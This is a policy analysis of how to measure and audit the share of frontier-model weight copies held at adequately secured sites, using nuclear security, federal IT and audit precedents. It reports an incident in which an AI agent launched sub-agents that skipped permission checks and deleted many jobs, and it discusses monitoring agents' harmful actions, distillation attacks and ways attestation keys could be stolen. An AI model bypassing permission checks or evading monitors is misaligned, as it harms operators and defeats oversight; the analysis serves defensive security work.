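Nuclear security specialists have used coverage shares like these for years. After the collapse of the Soviet Union, the United States paid for better security at buildings that held plutonium or highly enriched uranium, the materials needed for a nuclear bomb. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, worked with Harvard University on a series of reports that tracked how many buildings had received these upgrades.

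The programme had two grades of upgrade. "Rapid" upgrades took up to six months and included bricking over windows, hardening doors and installing radiation detectors at exits. "Comprehensive" upgrades usually took at least two years and added complete systems of barriers, intrusion detectors and accounting for the material. The US government planned to upgrade 225 buildings, but NTI (2008) estimated that about 245 held such material. The share of buildings secured by the end of September 2008 therefore depended on which grade was counted and which total was used.

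| Grade of upgrade | Share of the 225 buildings in the US plan | Share of about 245 buildings in total |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive (181 buildings) | just over 80% | 70–75% |
| At least rapid (about 209 buildings) | about 93% | about 85% |

An official and a critic could both have truthfully reported the share of buildings with upgrades, the official as 93 percent and the critic as perhaps 70 percent. Even a total of 245 may have been too low. The programme mostly paid for upgrades at buildings with plutonium or uranium above a certain enrichment, although less enriched uranium can also make a bomb. It also left out most sites that had only uranium fuel already used in a reactor, which thieves could still have found useful.

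The denominator could also change during the work. In 2005, the American and Russian presidents agreed to a plan to finish a set of upgrades by the end of 2008. US budget documents listed about 215 buildings in Russia, but officials later gave the number as 176. They said the first figure had mistakenly included 15 buildings outside Russia, and that they had "reclassified" 22 buildings at one site as outside the agreement, to complete later. There may have been good reasons for this, but taking 22 unfinished buildings off the list raises the percentage finished. A developer could raise its coverage figure the same way by moving a weak host to a separate list of "legacy" sites.

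The programme covered 97 of an estimated 110 to 130 warhead sites. It left out temporary storage places such as rail transfer points, where warheads might spend hours or days in transit. NTI also noticed that the US Defense Department had stopped claiming to cover all permanent storage locations and now claimed to cover all "requested" ones, which excluded every site for which Russia hadn't asked for help. The equivalent claim for an AI developer would be that it covered "all sites that agreed to an assessment".

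Counting buildings and counting material also gave different results. NTI's *Securing the Bomb 2005* (2005) found that about 56 percent of buildings had received upgrades by the end of September 2004, but more than half of the material was in buildings without even rapid upgrades. Comprehensive upgrades covered 26 percent of the material. The building figure probably included rapid upgrades, because a report that NTI (2021) posted online puts comprehensive upgrades at 54 percent of buildings a year later. In the ten-site example, counting sites gives the lower figure because the largest sites are the most secure, so nobody can tell in advance which method will give the higher one.

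By 2008, NTI considered the share of buildings a better measure than the share of material, though still a rough one, because a building with ten tons poses little more risk than a building with one ton. Either amount is enough for many bombs. The argument is even stronger for model weights, since a second copy is almost no use to a thief who has the first. This supports giving the share of sites more attention than the share of copies.

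None of these percentages showed that an upgraded building was safe enough. According to the report NTI posted in 2021, even buildings with comprehensive upgrades were unlikely to withstand the largest threats in Russia at the time, such as a surprise attack by 30 to 40 well-armed people or a conspiracy of half a dozen or more well-placed insiders. If adequate security had required stopping such threats, coverage would have been close to zero. Reported coverage at SL3 could give the same false reassurance about a model that attracts state-level attackers.

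The adequate level might also have to vary by place. *Preventing a Nuclear 9/11*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that security that is sufficient in Canada might not be in Pakistan, because the threat differs. The formula can allow for this if each site has its own required level. Suppose two of the four SL3 cloud regions are in countries where state agents could easily enter the building, and therefore need SL4. With 60 copies at each region, coverage falls from 94 to 82 percent by copies and from 60 to 40 percent by sites, even though security at every site is unchanged.

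### Managing to the number

NTI warned in 2005 that relying too much on one measure can mislead the people who manage a programme. Its example was an effort to convert research reactors to uranium unsuitable for bombs. The US government measured progress by the number of reactors converted. NTI argued that managers whose bonuses depended on that number would have little reason to help old reactors shut down, even though many more had shut down than had converted. At least 56 reactors that were impractical to convert weren't in the total.

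A developer could make the same mistake by measuring only how many sites it upgrades. In the ten-site example, deleting the 60 copies at the four weakest sites would raise SL3 coverage to 100 percent of both sites and copies without upgrading any site. Russia's navy similarly moved its nuclear fuel into fewer buildings.

Counting installed equipment can also be misleading. NTI noted that guards might turn off intrusion detectors that gave too many false alarms, and that progress towards a good security culture is much harder to measure. It suggested measuring results directly where possible. In the 1990s, for example, US customs officials wanted to stop drug smugglers from driving straight through border inspections. They realised that reported incidents could fall because inspectors were too frightened or corrupt to report them. They therefore also tracked the price smugglers had to pay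 a driver, initially $5,000, which should rise if the inspections worked.

Thefts of frontier models are too rare to estimate a reliable theft rate. Nuclear smuggling has the same problem, and NTI suggested recording how often government testers got material across a border undetected. An AI developer could similarly report the share of its sites where a test team tried and failed to take the weights. Results from many sites would be more informative than one failed attack.

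### Scores for countries and federal agencies

NTI also publishes an index that ranks countries by nuclear security. ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol. 20 No. 2* describes an older edition, which ranked 24 countries with bomb-usable material on protection against theft and 45 countries with nuclear facilities on protection against sabotage. Separate rankings make sense because a country can protect well against one threat and poorly against the other. Australia, which has only a small quantity of material, ranked first for protection against theft, and Finland ranked first for protection against sabotage.

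Among nuclear-armed states, the United States, Britain and France all received high scores for security, but the index scores whole countries, so it can't show whether a country's worst building is much worse than the rest. An overall score can also hide weaknesses in a particular kind of protection. Only nine of the 24 countries scored well on cybersecurity, and some had none of the basic laws and regulations for it. A company-wide grade for AI security can likewise hide a weak site or a weak kind of protection.

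Countries also differ from AI developers in how much outsiders can learn about them. Most governments keep their nuclear security arrangements secret, and NTI found no comprehensive measure of global progress in 2008. The summary of *Securing the Bomb 2008* instead assesses each category of country separately, in words. For Russia and its neighbours, it reports that planned upgrades were almost complete but that some sites weren't covered, which a single percentage couldn't have shown.

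US federal agencies have to combine results from many computer systems. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act requires each agency to keep an inventory of its major systems and to have its security programme independently evaluated every year. Agencies sort their systems into low, moderate and high impact according to how much harm a breach could do. They can then report a percentage for the high-impact systems alone, so that hundreds of unimportant systems don't outweigh a few vital ones. A developer could similarly calculate a separate coverage share for each model.

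The inspectors general who carry out most of these evaluations rate agencies on a five-level maturity scale, where level 4 generally counts as effective. Their guidance long set the rating for each area of security at the most common level among its questions, but moved towards averages in the early 2020s. Suppose an agency is at level 4 on six questions and level 1 on four. The most common level is 4, so the agency looks effective, while the average is 2.8. The average reflects the four low scores, but high scores can still offset them. If one of the low scores concerns who can log in as an administrator, an intruder may not need any other weakness.

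Across the ten invented sites, the most common level is SL4 when counting copies and SL3 when counting sites. The contractor's three copies do not affect either result.

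## What a high coverage share conceals

In the ten-site example, 94 percent of the copies are at sites that meet SL3, and the contractor's three copies barely affect the figure. Yet a thief who steals any one of those three has the whole model. The same figure would be reassuring for most kinds of property. If a shop chain kept 94 percent of its bicycles behind good locks, the weak locks would put only 6 percent of its stock at risk. Similarly, a thief who copies one patient's file learns about only that patient.

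Model weights differ because every copy contains the whole model. Someone who steals one of the contractor's files has the full model and can easily duplicate it. Good security on 940 of the 1,000 copies would then not keep the model from the thief.

The theft would barely change the coverage share. If the developer counted the stolen copy in its inventory as one more at an inadequate site, coverage would fall from 94 to 93.9 percent (940 ÷ 1,001).

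### The chance of at least one theft

A more direct measure of the danger is the chance that someone steals at least one copy within a year. Calculating it requires each site's yearly probability of theft, and there seem to be no published data for estimating that. RAND's feasibility scores estimate how likely a single operation is to succeed, but a yearly probability also depends on how many operations attackers attempt.

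The following probabilities are therefore only illustrative. Suppose the yearly chance of a theft is 0.1 percent at each SL4 site, 1 percent at SL3, 10 percent at SL2 and 30 percent at SL1, and that the sites are independent, so a theft at one doesn't affect the odds at another. The chance that a site gets through the year without a theft is 1 − p, where p is its yearly probability. Multiplying these chances for all ten sites gives the chance that the developer loses nothing:

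chance of at least one theft = 1 − (0.999² × 0.99⁴ × 0.9³ × 0.7) = 1 − 0.489 = 51 percent

A developer with 94 percent coverage would therefore be slightly more likely than not to lose its model within a year.

The ten probabilities add up to 0.642, the average number of sites that would lose a copy each year. The contractor and the three SL2 regions account for 0.6 of this, or 93 percent, although they hold only 6 percent of the copies. Making both campuses impossible to rob would fully protect 700 copies but lower the overall risk only from 51.1 to 51.0 percent.

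The table compares several changes the developer could make.

| Change | Coverage by copies | Coverage by sites | Chance of a theft within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 60% | 51% |
| Withdraw the contractor's 3 copies | 94.3% | 67% | 30% |
| Raise the three SL2 regions to SL3 | 99.7% | 90% | 35% |
| Do both | 100% | 100% | 7% |
| Add 1,000 copies at a secure campus | 97% | 60% | 51% |
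| Open 20 more SL3 regions with 60 copies each | 97.3% | 87% | 60% |

Withdrawing the contractor's copies reduces the risk more than any other single change, but it raises coverage by copies by only 0.3 percentage points. Upgrading the three regions raises coverage far more but reduces the risk less. It is probably also slower, since the SL3 controls take months to introduce, while deleting three files might take an afternoon. The developer would still have to make sure that the contractor hadn't kept a backup.

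This ranking depends on the 30 percent yearly risk assumed for the contractor. If it were below about 25 percent, upgrading the three regions would reduce the overall risk more.

Adding 1,000 copies at a campus does not change the calculated theft risk because the calculation uses one probability per site, however many copies the site holds. The actual risk could rise slightly, since a larger campus needs more staff and repairs and may attract more attackers. Opening 20 new regions clearly raises the risk because each is another place to steal from. Coverage still improves, both by copies and by sites, because each new region meets SL3. A growing company could therefore report better coverage every year while its model became easier to steal.

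Even complete coverage leaves a 7 percent chance of theft each year in this example, mostly from the seven regions at SL3. Over five years, the chance is about 30 percent.

### Attackers who choose their target

The calculation so far assumes that each site faces its own attackers. Suppose instead that there is one thief, who can make only one attempt this year. The chance of success depends heavily on how the thief picks a target.

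| How the thief picks a target | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| One of the 1,000 copies at random | 1% |
| One of the ten sites at random | 6.4% |
| The weakest site | 30% |

Measuring coverage by the share of copies that are secured makes sense for a thief who picks a copy at random and so usually ends up at a guarded campus. A real thief would have no reason to pick at random.

The value of each repair also changes if the thief knows which site is weakest. Upgrading only the three SL2 regions achieves nothing, because the thief goes to the contractor and still has a 30 percent chance of success. Withdrawing the contractor's copies cuts that chance to 10 percent, since the best remaining targets are at SL2. Doing both cuts it to 1 percent.

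Thieves don't always know which site is weakest. A large campus is easy to find, but outsiders may be as unaware of a contractor's disk as the developer's own security team is. The contractor's employees know about it, though, and former employees of the developer may too. The chance that a single attempt succeeds is therefore probably between 6.4 and 30 percent.

### When many sites fail together

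Sites that belong to one developer are rarely independent. They may share administrators, software, a type of chip or the service that supplies their decryption keys, so a single flaw could open several sites at once.

This doesn't always make a theft more likely. If each site's own probability stays the same, the chance of at least one theft is between 30 percent, the highest of the ten probabilities, and 64 percent, their sum. It would be 30 percent if the other sites only failed in years when the contractor did too, and 64 percent if no two sites ever failed in the same year.

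Thefts that happen together are less of a problem for weights than for most goods, because a thief gains almost nothing from a second copy. Suppose seven SL3 regions each have a 1 percent yearly risk of theft. If the risks are independent, the chance of the model being stolen that year is 6.8 percent. If the risks all come from one flaw that exposes all seven regions at once, the chance is 1 percent.

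The main danger is a shared weakness that the grading missed, which leaves every site less secure than its grade suggests. Suppose one administration system can open all ten sites, and there is a 5 percent chance each year that an intruder takes it over. Such a shared system matters more as the individual sites improve. It raises the risk from 51 to 54 percent in the original example, and from 7 to 12 percent if the developer has already made both repairs.

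In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic sorts attacks on its weights into six categories: compromised employee devices, attacks through suppliers, physical attacks, attacks on cloud infrastructure, privilege escalation, and data exfiltration. Physical attacks are the most clearly tied to one building. An attack through a supplier or a cloud administrator's account could reach many sites.

Several of Anthropic's ten notable controls, such as two-person approval and central monitoring, seem to apply across the company, so one improvement can protect many sites. Anthropic also says it tries to layer controls that block attacks, detect them and limit the damage, so one failure shouldn't be enough for a theft. But layers provide less protection if they depend on the same accounts. An administrator who can change the approval rules and turn off the monitoring could defeat two layers at once.

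Shared weaknesses can also make the coverage share fall suddenly. Suppose the four SL3 regions in the example use the same type of chip, and researchers find a flaw that drops all four to SL2. Coverage by copies would fall from 94 to 70 percent in a day. A developer could prepare for this by listing its shared systems and recalculating coverage as if each one in turn had failed. If one administration system could open every site, the recalculated figure for that system would be zero.

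### Forgotten copies, transfers and brief lapses

The inventory may be incomplete, as the two-scan method for estimating missed copies showed. One forgotten copy barely changes the coverage share but can greatly increase the risk. Suppose the developer has made both repairs and reports 100 percent coverage of its remaining 997 copies, but a former researcher's server still holds one more at SL1. True coverage is 997 ÷ 998 = 99.9 percent, but the yearly chance of a theft is 35 percent instead of 7 percent.

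Weights in transit aren't at any storage site, so the formula leaves them out too. When OpenAI took the o3 weights to Los Alamos in locked briefcases, as Vox reported, a count before or after the trip would have missed the journey itself. Even if each trip had only a 0.1 percent chance of theft, a developer that sent weights by courier every week would face about a 5 percent chance of theft over a year. That is almost as high as the risk from all nine remaining sites after both repairs.

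A site can also lose its security briefly. Suppose an SL3 region with 60 copies falls to SL1 for a week because someone misconfigures its access controls. If attacks are equally likely on any day, that week raises the region's yearly risk from 1 percent to about 1.7 percent, but coverage measured in copy-days falls by only about 0.1 percentage points. An inspector who visits on one random day of the year has a 2 percent chance of arriving during the lapse. The risk is higher if attackers watch for such mistakes, because they will attack that week.

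### Filters that were off for eleven months

A developer can also believe that a control is working when it isn't. Anthropic disclosed such a case in its August 2026 Risk Report. The case involved filters against model misuse rather than weight security, but a control on weights could fail in the same way.

In May 2025, Anthropic first deployed models with filters that block requests for help with biological weapons. Until April 2026, the filters didn't run on any traffic from the platforms where outside contractors rate and test the company's models. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people vetted by outside vendors had access to these platforms. Many of the vendors couldn't have screened out even the less sophisticated weapons makers that Anthropic worries about.

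The Next Web and Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) both report that a single setting, meant only for internal use, disabled the blocking and recording of dangerous requests. This is partly why nobody noticed that the filters were off. A chart of recorded alerts would have shown none from these platforms, just as it would have if the filters had been working and nobody had asked anything dangerous.

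Anthropic's February risk report also "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", so even a careful check of everything the report covered would have missed them. Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the risk as of February from "very low" to "low".

Anthropic could at least investigate afterwards, because it still had the conversations. It used a model to search them for dangerous biological content, which flagged 1,197 transcripts. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

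Such a review might be impossible for weights. If a site went eleven months without recording who opened its weight files, it might have no other record to search. Copying a file also doesn't change it, so inspecting the files wouldn't show whether they had been copied.

Another incident in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* shows how much detection can depend on visible damage. An employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started further agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone, but nothing would have been missing if the agent had copied something instead.

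thezvi is less troubled by the filter mistake itself than by how long such mistakes last and how much traffic they affect. Anthropic draws a similar conclusion, writing that the discovery suggests "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Its rivals may well have similar gaps. The Next Web notes that none of them has published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

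A coverage share should count a site as adequately secured only if someone has confirmed that its controls work, not merely if nobody has reported a failure.

### Know-how and imitation

A rival can gain much of a model's value without stealing any copy of its weights, for example by learning the developer's methods, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights. They point out that a better training method can improve every model a thief builds from then on, whereas a weight file provides only one finished model.

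Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train the model to give better answers. Someone who stole the method before it was published wouldn't have gained a model, but they could have made any language model they trained much more useful and kept that advantage in later generations of models.

Methods are less useful to a thief who lacks the computing power, data and engineers to apply them. A small criminal group might therefore prefer to steal the weights, while a large state laboratory might prefer the methods. The criminal group could still sell stolen methods to someone with more resources.

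A company may protect its weights and its methods to very different degrees. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that a developer might reasonably aim for SL4 for its weights and only SL2 for its methods. It could then report 100 percent coverage of its weights at SL4 even if a rival had learned its best training technique by talking to an employee. The experts they consulted rated threats involving people as highly feasible even for the weakest class of attacker. The two kinds of theft also overlap, because stolen weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

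Better methods also gradually reduce the value of guarding any one model. According to figures cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival could match today's model in two years with an eighth of the computing power, without stealing it.

Someone can also gain a model's abilities by distilling it, which means training another model on its answers. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* counts such an attack as successful if someone gathers roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and uses them to make a model clearly better at high-risk tasks, such as hacking. Anthropic makes distillation harder by summarising the model's reasoning and having a smaller model rewrite some of the text the original model produces between actions. At the time of the report, these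 defences protected only one model, Fable 5, and Anthropic described them as not yet highly robust. The distilled model is on someone else's machines, so it never appears in the developer's inventory.

### Changing what counts

A developer can raise its coverage share by changing a definition without improving security. This isn't necessarily dishonest, since definitions sometimes need to change and managers naturally prefer the version that makes their work look better.

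A developer can raise its coverage share without securing any more copies by no longer counting an older model as "frontier." Suppose a developer reports a combined figure for two frontier models. The newer model has 1,000 copies, 940 of them adequately secured, and the older one has 2,000 copies, 1,200 of them adequately secured. Combined coverage is 2,140 ÷ 3,000 = 71 percent. If the developer decides that the older model is no longer at the frontier, coverage rises to 94 percent. RAND's definition makes this harder because it compares a model with others that existed when it was developed, so a model doesn't stop being a frontier model as it ages.

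Redrawing site boundaries can also raise coverage by sites, either by splitting well-guarded campuses into many sites, as in the earlier example, or by merging weak ones. If the developer listed the three SL2 regions and the contractor as a single "partner environment", six of its seven sites would meet SL3. Coverage by sites would rise from 60 to 86 percent, although a thief could still target the same four weak locations.

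Rewording a policy can also change which security level counts as adequate. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons once covered AI that could "significantly help" people make them. The Next Web reports that it now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic says its models may give significant help but don't meet the new threshold. thezvi considers the narrower wording a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring other ways an AI could contribute.

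In its current policy, Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with SL4 for models past this threshold. If that recommendation had applied under the old wording, the change in wording could have lowered the security level counted as adequate for some models and so raised their coverage share.

### When a partial figure is useful

A partial coverage share is still useful because it can show whether a company is making progress, and it counts improvements that an all-or-nothing rule misses. For example, upgrading the three SL2 regions doesn't change the weakest-site level, but it makes a theft less likely unless every attacker targets the weakest site.

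Anthropic describes the goals in its Roadmap as a "forcing function". A public coverage target could also act as one by pushing cloud providers, security teams and researchers to coordinate. It could guide spending too, if managers see the results for each site and can compare the cost of a repair with the risk it removes.

How closely coverage tracks risk depends on how likely theft is at each site. Suppose a developer has 20 equally weak sites, and thefts at different sites are independent. The developer upgrades the sites one by one, and each upgrade cuts that site's yearly risk of theft by a factor of ten.

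| Sites upgraded | Risk if each site goes from 10% to 1% | Risk if each site goes from 1% to 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 88% | 18% |
| 10 of 20 | 68% | 10% |
| 20 of 20 | 18% | 2% |

When the risk of theft at each site is low, upgrading ten of the 20 sites brings nearly half the benefit of upgrading them all, so the share of sites upgraded is a good measure of progress. When the risk is high, the same ten upgrades bring less than a third of the benefit, because the ten remaining weak sites still make a theft likely. If a thief can always find the weakest site and makes only one attempt, the first 19 upgrades bring no benefit.

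A partial figure is therefore most useful when the inventory is nearly complete, the weak sites are about equally weak, each has a low chance of theft, and attackers can't easily tell them apart.

Partial coverage works better for monitoring AI agents than for protecting weights, because a monitoring system needs to catch only one harmful action, while an attacker needs only one poorly secured site to steal the weights. Suppose a system checks a random 25 percent of an agent's actions and recognises every harmful one it checks. An agent that takes ten harmful actions has a 94 percent chance of being caught at least once. But coverage can be too low to help even with monitoring. If the system checks only 0.2 percent of actions, the chance of catching the same agent is 2 percent.

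The share of copies is also more meaningful for sabotage than for theft. Someone who alters the weights at a cloud region holding 60 of the 1,000 copies affects roughly 6 percent of the model's users, if every copy serves about the same number of people. The other copies still work correctly, and the developer can use one to replace the altered ones. But if the attacker reaches the master file from which all the sites load the model, the damage may spread to every site and leave the developer without a clean copy.

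## Checking and publishing the figures

If a developer announced that 94 percent of the copies of its model weights were at adequately secured sites, nobody outside the company could tell whether the figure was right. The developer would have supplied the inventory and the site grades, and probably decided what counts as adequate too. To test the claim, an outsider would need to be given access to records, buildings or machines.

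### What audits found in other industries

Companies' own statements about their security have a poor record. Mitch and colleagues describe two American cases in which an agency relied on such statements and later checked a sample. The health department let health-care companies assess their own protection of patient data. When it later audited some of them, it found widespread failures, and many lacked basic safeguards. The Defense Department let contractors declare that they met its cybersecurity rules, but audits in 2019 found missing multifactor authentication and poor protection of sensitive information. The companies weren't necessarily lying, since even well-intentioned organisations may fall short without independent checks.

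Outside checks can fail too. In the payment-card industry, companies use scanning tools to show that their networks are secure. Independent tests found that some scanners didn't consistently detect known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses sometimes received certificates. In health care, the number of investigators fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023. At one point there were 60 for more than a million organisations.

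There are few frontier developers, so 60 inspectors might be plenty. Finding inspectors with the right skills could be harder, and one who doesn't understand how a training cluster works may have to accept whatever explanation the developer gives. Mitch and colleagues also caution that there is too little public data to show which of these regimes produced the best security. The cases are therefore good evidence that audits uncover broken rules, but weaker evidence that they prevent thefts.

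### Four ways to check a site

| Method | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | Inventories, contracts, approval logs, earlier audit findings | Controls that exist only on paper | The developer, and the host for its own records |
| Site inspection | Guards, locks, visitor procedures, the machines actually present | Remote access, and anything that changes after the visit | Whoever controls the building |
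| Test attack | Whether a particular route to the weights works | Routes the team didn't try | The developer and, at a rented site, the host |
| Attestation | The hardware and software a machine is running | Staff, guards, and copies on machines that don't take part | The chip maker, the host and the developer |

Document review is the cheapest method, so a reviewer can apply it to every site. It works best when the reviewer compares records that different people keep for different reasons. For example, the finance department has a bill for every cloud region where the company rents AI chips. If the company pays for chips in a region that isn't in the inventory, the reviewer should ask what those chips are running.

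Inspection needs little technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a scheme in which inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Countries could start this immediately, whereas most of the technical alternatives still need years of research. But an inspector looking at a rack of servers can't see which model is in their memory. Counting chips gives an upper limit on the number of running copies, but it doesn't cover files stored on disks.

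A test attack gives an outside assessor more assurance if the assessor chooses the site and the date. At a rented site, the host also has to agree, since an attack could disrupt its other customers. If the host refuses, the assessor can use only the weaker methods.

Employees can fill some of the gaps. For example, an engineer may well remember a server that appears in no record. According to the same work on international agreements, interviews and whistleblower programmes should be effective for checking a wide range of claims.

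### Releasing keys only to approved machines

Attestation becomes more useful when a machine needs it to obtain the key to the weights. One possible arrangement works as follows.

1. The developer encrypts the weight files and keeps the key in a separate service under its own control.
2. A machine that is about to run the model asks the service for the key. The service replies with a random number that it has never used before.
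3. The machine's chip measures the hardware and software, adds the random number, and signs the result with a private key built into the chip. The random number stops anyone from reusing an old statement.
4. The service checks the signature with the chip maker's certificate and compares the measurements with a list of approved ones.
5. If they match, the service sends the decryption key in a form that only the protected part of that machine can open.
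6. The service records the time, the chip, the model and the software version.
7. The machine decrypts the weights in protected memory. Its permission expires after a set period, perhaps a day, and it then has to ask again.

The record from step 6 lists every machine that can currently use the weights. If the hypothetical trillion-weight model runs on groups of 16 chips, 10,000 chips with valid permission correspond to 625 running copies. An auditor can compare the record with the inventory, and any machine that appears only in the record points to a copy the developer forgot. If the developer sends an outside party a short fingerprint of the record every day, nobody can later change the record without detection.

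The record is complete only if no unencrypted copy exists elsewhere. If a researcher saved one before the developer introduced the system, it would not appear in the record. Training also keeps creating new weights, so the cluster has to encrypt each checkpoint before storing it.

The record also identifies chips but not where they are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests measuring how quickly a chip responds to servers at known locations. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that responds within one millisecond is at most 100 kilometres away. This could confirm the country or region, but it couldn't distinguish a guarded hall from the office next door. It would also require better protection against tampering, either in new chips or in an extra processor beside existing ones.

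### When the operator can open the machine

Running a model for users inside such protected hardware is called confidential inference. It keeps the host's administrators from reading the weights through software, but the host's staff can still physically open the servers.

Someone with time and equipment can try to tap the connections between hardware components. They can also try to measure a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions, from which IAPS says attackers can infer secrets such as encryption keys. IAPS thinks today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against this kind of attack, and hard for independent researchers to examine because the designs are secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states.

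Stealing the private key that a chip uses to sign its attestations would do the most damage. Whoever extracts that key could make an ordinary computer pass for the approved chip. The key service would then release the weights to that computer and record a routine request from an approved machine. An auditor who relied on that record would count the stolen copy as adequately secured.

Attestation is therefore good evidence that weights are protected from administrators who work remotely, and from technicians who never have a machine to themselves for long. It is weaker evidence that they are protected from a host's senior managers, or from a state that can order the host to cooperate. Whether a rented site passes can depend on which of these threats the adequate level covers.

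Physical checks can make up for some of this. Cameras, tamper-evident seals and a rule that nobody services a machine alone would make it harder to attach equipment unnoticed. Researchers have also proposed an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, one version of this hardware could probably be ready in less than two years and then fitted to existing chips.

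### What a sample of sites can show

Inspections cost money, so an outsider will usually visit only some sites. Suppose an inspector makes 30 visits, each to a randomly chosen site on a randomly chosen day, and every site passes. If 10 percent of sites were failing on a typical day, the chance of 30 passes would be 0.9³⁰ = 4.2 percent. The inspector can therefore rule out a failure rate of 10 percent or more at the usual 95 percent confidence level, but not a rate of 9 percent. When every site passes, dividing three by the number of visits gives approximately the lowest failure rate that can be ruled out, in this case 3 ÷ 30 = 10 percent. Ruling out a rate of 5 percent takes 59 visits without a failure, and 1 percent takes 299.

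Thirty clean visits would support a claim that coverage by sites is at least 90 percent, but would give little support to a claim of 99 percent.

Random inspections can easily miss a single bad site. If one of a developer's 40 sites is inadequate, an inspector who visits 10 at random has a 75 percent chance of missing it. The chance of missing every bad site falls as the number of bad sites grows.

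| Inadequate sites among 40 | Coverage by sites | Chance that 10 random inspections find none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5% | 75% |
| 2 | 95% | 56% |
| 4 | 90% | 30% |
| 9 | 77.5% | 5% |

If only one of the 40 sites is bad, the inspector would have to visit 38 to have a 95 percent chance of finding it. These figures also assume that inspectors recognise every bad site they visit. If they overlook one in five, an inspector who visits 10 sites has an 80 percent chance of missing the only bad one.

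Inspecting a sample of sites can give a reasonable estimate of a coverage share, but confirming the weakest-site level requires checking practically every site, because a single site determines it. Finding one SL1 site is enough to show that the level is no higher than SL1. But if an inspector visits 10 of 40 sites and finds them all at SL3 or above, any of the other 30 could still be below SL3.

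Sampling copies would make this worse. In the ten-site example, the contractor holds three of the 1,000 copies, so an inspector who visited the sites holding 30 randomly chosen copies would miss the contractor 91 percent of the time.

An inspector can improve the chance of finding a badly secured site by using site records to decide where to go. The US nuclear regulator collects performance reports from everyone it licenses and directs its inspections towards those with repeated or serious problems, according to Mitch and colleagues. An AI inspector could similarly review the documents for all 40 sites and visit the 10 that look most doubtful. If a bad site has an 80 percent chance of being among those 10, the chance of missing it falls from 75 percent under random selection to 20 percent. But those 10 sites wouldn't be typical, so their failure rate couldn't be used to estimate the rate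 for all 40. A sensible programme would use some random visits to estimate the coverage share and the rest to look for the worst site.

Visiting a different 10 sites each year would cover all 40 in four years. If the 10 were instead drawn at random from all 40 each year, any given site would have a 32 percent chance of not being visited in that time. Under rotation, though, staff at a site that passed last year know that inspectors won't be back for a while, so a few surprise return visits would help.

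An inspector can only draw sites from the developer's list. Before the draw, the developer could send the inspector a digital fingerprint of the full list without revealing the list itself. The inspector could then detect whether the developer later removed a site it didn't want inspected, but not whether it had left a site off the list from the start.

### Audit and reporting duties that could carry the figure

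The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is the first US law to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). It covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028 each must publish a safety framework describing how the company protects "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised modification or transfer. Each must also hire an independent auditor every year.

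The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, although the developer may insist that the auditor read them on site and take no notes away. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted version of the audit report. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

The Act requires a developer to follow its own framework, but it doesn't require a coverage share or an inventory of copies. If the developer had written a coverage target into its framework, an auditor would have to check it. The penalty for breaking a framework or making a misleading statement about compliance is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A million dollars is at most 0.2 percent of the revenue of any company covered. Even so, the risk of a penalty could discourage developers from setting a precise target that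 an auditor could test, since a vague description of good practice might avoid that risk.

Other parts of the Act are less useful for weights. The disclosure statement that developers must file from 2027 lists their headquarters and their offices in Illinois, but not their storage sites. A theft of weights is a reportable incident only if it results in death or injury, so the state might have no record of a theft in which a whole model was copied. Developers may not report thefts voluntarily either. IAPS notes that OpenAI chose not to notify the authorities after a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker was acting alone.

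California regulates auditors without requiring frontier developers to hire one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither California's frontier law nor New York's requires an independent audit. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the text of the act that creates California's auditor registry. From 2029, anyone who audits the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law must register. The act contains nothing specific to weights, but its disclosure rule would suit a coverage figure well. Auditors must report anything within the audit's scope that they did not assess and any important gaps in access. An auditor who visited only 10 of 40 sites, or was turned away by a host, would have to disclose that. Auditors also can't assess systems they helped to design.

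According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a companion act requires the state to arrange by 2028 for the designation of expert organisations that assess AI risks. Senator Jerry McNerney's office describes the scheme as voluntary. The scheme's working groups will help identify standards, which could include a common way of counting copies and sites.

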